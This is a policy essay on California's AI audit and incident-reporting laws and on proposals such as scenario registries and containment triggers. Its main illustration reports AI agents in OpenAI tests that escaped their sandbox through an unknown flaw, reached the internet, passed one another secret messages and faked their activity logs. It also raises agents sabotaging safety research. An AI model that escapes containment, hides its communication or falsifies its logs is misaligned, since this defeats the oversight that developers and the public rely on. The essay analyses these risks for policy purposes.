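California's two new laws on AI auditors show how much one measure can depend on another. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, such an audit still mostly checks a company against its own promises. If legislators adopt the standards that Newsom has since recommended, the same auditors will have firmer requirements to check against. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national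 and international standards were still developing.

### Three ways a catastrophe could happen

The table follows three chains of events under the American state laws and marks what each shared measure could do.

| | A customer uses a model to make a virus | A foreign state steals the weights | Agents escape during a company's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Bind the company to safeguards it chose | Describe a level of security it chose | Go to the state as confidential summaries |
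| Evaluations and audits | Can reveal the ability before release | Can reveal a broken security promise | Can reveal the tendency, or set off the escape |
| Incident reporting | Starts after mass harm | Starts after a death or injury | Starts after a death or injury, or with some kinds of deception |
| Whistleblower protection | Risk staff can warn the state before release | Risk staff can report neglected security | Risk staff can report a danger above the legal threshold |
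| Weight security | Prevents copies without safeguards | Stops most thieves, but probably not the strongest states | Can hinder a model that copies itself |
| Where the chain breaks | No official can halt the release | Nobody can recall the copy | Nobody outside may hear in time |

In the weapons case, the shared measures help mostly before release. Testers can find that the model gives dangerous help, and an employee can warn the state if managers ignore the result. After that, the outcome depends on what the company decides. If police catch the customer before anyone is hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident to the state, and other developers may not learn that the same trick works on their models.

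SB 53 also has a gap. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that the law doesn't count a model's answer as a catastrophic risk if people could already find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But a model may be dangerous because it combines scattered papers and corrects a beginner's mistakes, and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether those papers were "substantially similar" to its answer.

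Theft is different because a stopping power adds little once the stolen copy is abroad. Good security matters more here than in either of the other cases. An early report could still help, since software companies could fix the flaws that the stolen model is good at finding before the thief exploits them. The most useful measure to combine with a theft report is therefore an emergency plan.

The summer's break-ins test the third chain. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service linking their test environment to the outside and moved between machines until they reached the internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected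 it to its own tests. Even a strict duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would not have produced a report until OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency office, confirmed to legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but these agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

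OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. It let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The public could therefore learn a good deal about the agents from their report, but very little about the company. An auditor with a legal right to see internal records, such as the auditors Illinois will require from 2028, could ask what managers knew in May.

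OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). With monitoring, companies would learn sooner that they have something to report. But the proposal covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would not cover an agent that quietly sabotaged its own developer's safety research, which people who fear loss of control consider one of the worst cases.

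### What to work on first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose building government knowledge and staff now. Agencies need years to hire experts and learn to handle secret material, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will regulate badly. The burden on companies can be tiny. By their calculation, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on such measures, because even a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition would justify the cost.

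They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use these to punish its opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. In the example, they would secure the 4 percent now and leave the other 26 until the need is clear. That is sensible if a dangerous model gives months of warning, but much less so if the first warning comes after someone has been harmed. They also argued in April 2026 that far-reaching measures had no realistic chance. That still holds for a treaty banning frontier development, but by September Congress was seriously considering a power to block models.

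Others would concentrate on the few measures that matter most if AI soon surpasses people at nearly everything. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh sorts possible futures into four plans. The best is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, and the worst is a race between companies that ignore the risk. Marsh considers the agreement the least likely of the four but recommends measures that would make it easier to reach.

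The first is a two-year joint committee of Congress with its own staff and the power to summon the heads of AI companies. The second is a registry of advanced chips, so that each country could check the other for hidden data centres. The third is equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep most of their income during a slowdown, so they would have less reason to fight it.

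Someone who expects slow progress would see little point in the chip registry or the new equipment, so this is not a no-regret programme. Its author is also unsure about one of the shared measures. Protection against the strongest states would greatly reduce theft, but it could hide a company's progress from everyone else. It could also encourage racing, because developers have less reason to race ahead if they expect rivals to steal their models. Most of the security camp would reject that argument, since theft hands the model to a rival state. Still, a shared measure can have an uncertain effect on the worst outcomes even if it clearly helps with ordinary ones.

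*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) starts from the likelihood that prevention will sometimes fail. Company frameworks specify when a company will tighten its own safeguards, but rarely what it will do if a model has copied itself elsewhere and nobody knows how dangerous the copy is. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans to find gaps. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own conditions for acting were met.

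The reasoning comes partly from experiments on climate cooperation. Players who share the cost of avoiding a disaster stop contributing when they don't know where the danger point is, even though they all want to avoid the disaster. If companies filed plans in advance, each would at least know what the others intend. Mengesha admits that companies might file plans they have no means or intention of carrying out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. Still, the bond would put some pressure on a company to stop where no official can force it to.

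### Does gathering evidence become a reason to wait?

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used the strategy of collecting information first, spending decades asking for more research before governments acted. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Evidence about unprecedented disasters also tends to come late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and those flights made engineers less attentive to warnings.

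Casper and colleagues reply that ignorance is a fair but not decisive argument for postponing a ban, and also an argument for requiring reports now. This is persuasive, but legislators would still have to decide how much evidence is enough for the ban, and a company that dislikes their answer can always ask for another year of reports.

Waiting has already had some drawbacks for California. In 2024 eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging him to reject SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill, and calling its concerns hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by very roughly two years, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who signed the letter, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs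 at the federal level.

The evidence did come, and Newsom changed course within two months, as a defender of waiting could point out. But this depended on Hugging Face catching the intruders, OpenAI choosing to explain, and the attack being mild enough to learn from. Legislators can rely less on such luck by writing the trigger into law in advance. For example, a statute could require a developer whose agents escape a test environment and reach an outside system to suspend similar tests until an independent evaluator approves the containment. People who think such escapes are unlikely could accept the rule because they would expect it to apply rarely, and nobody would have to negotiate it during an attack.
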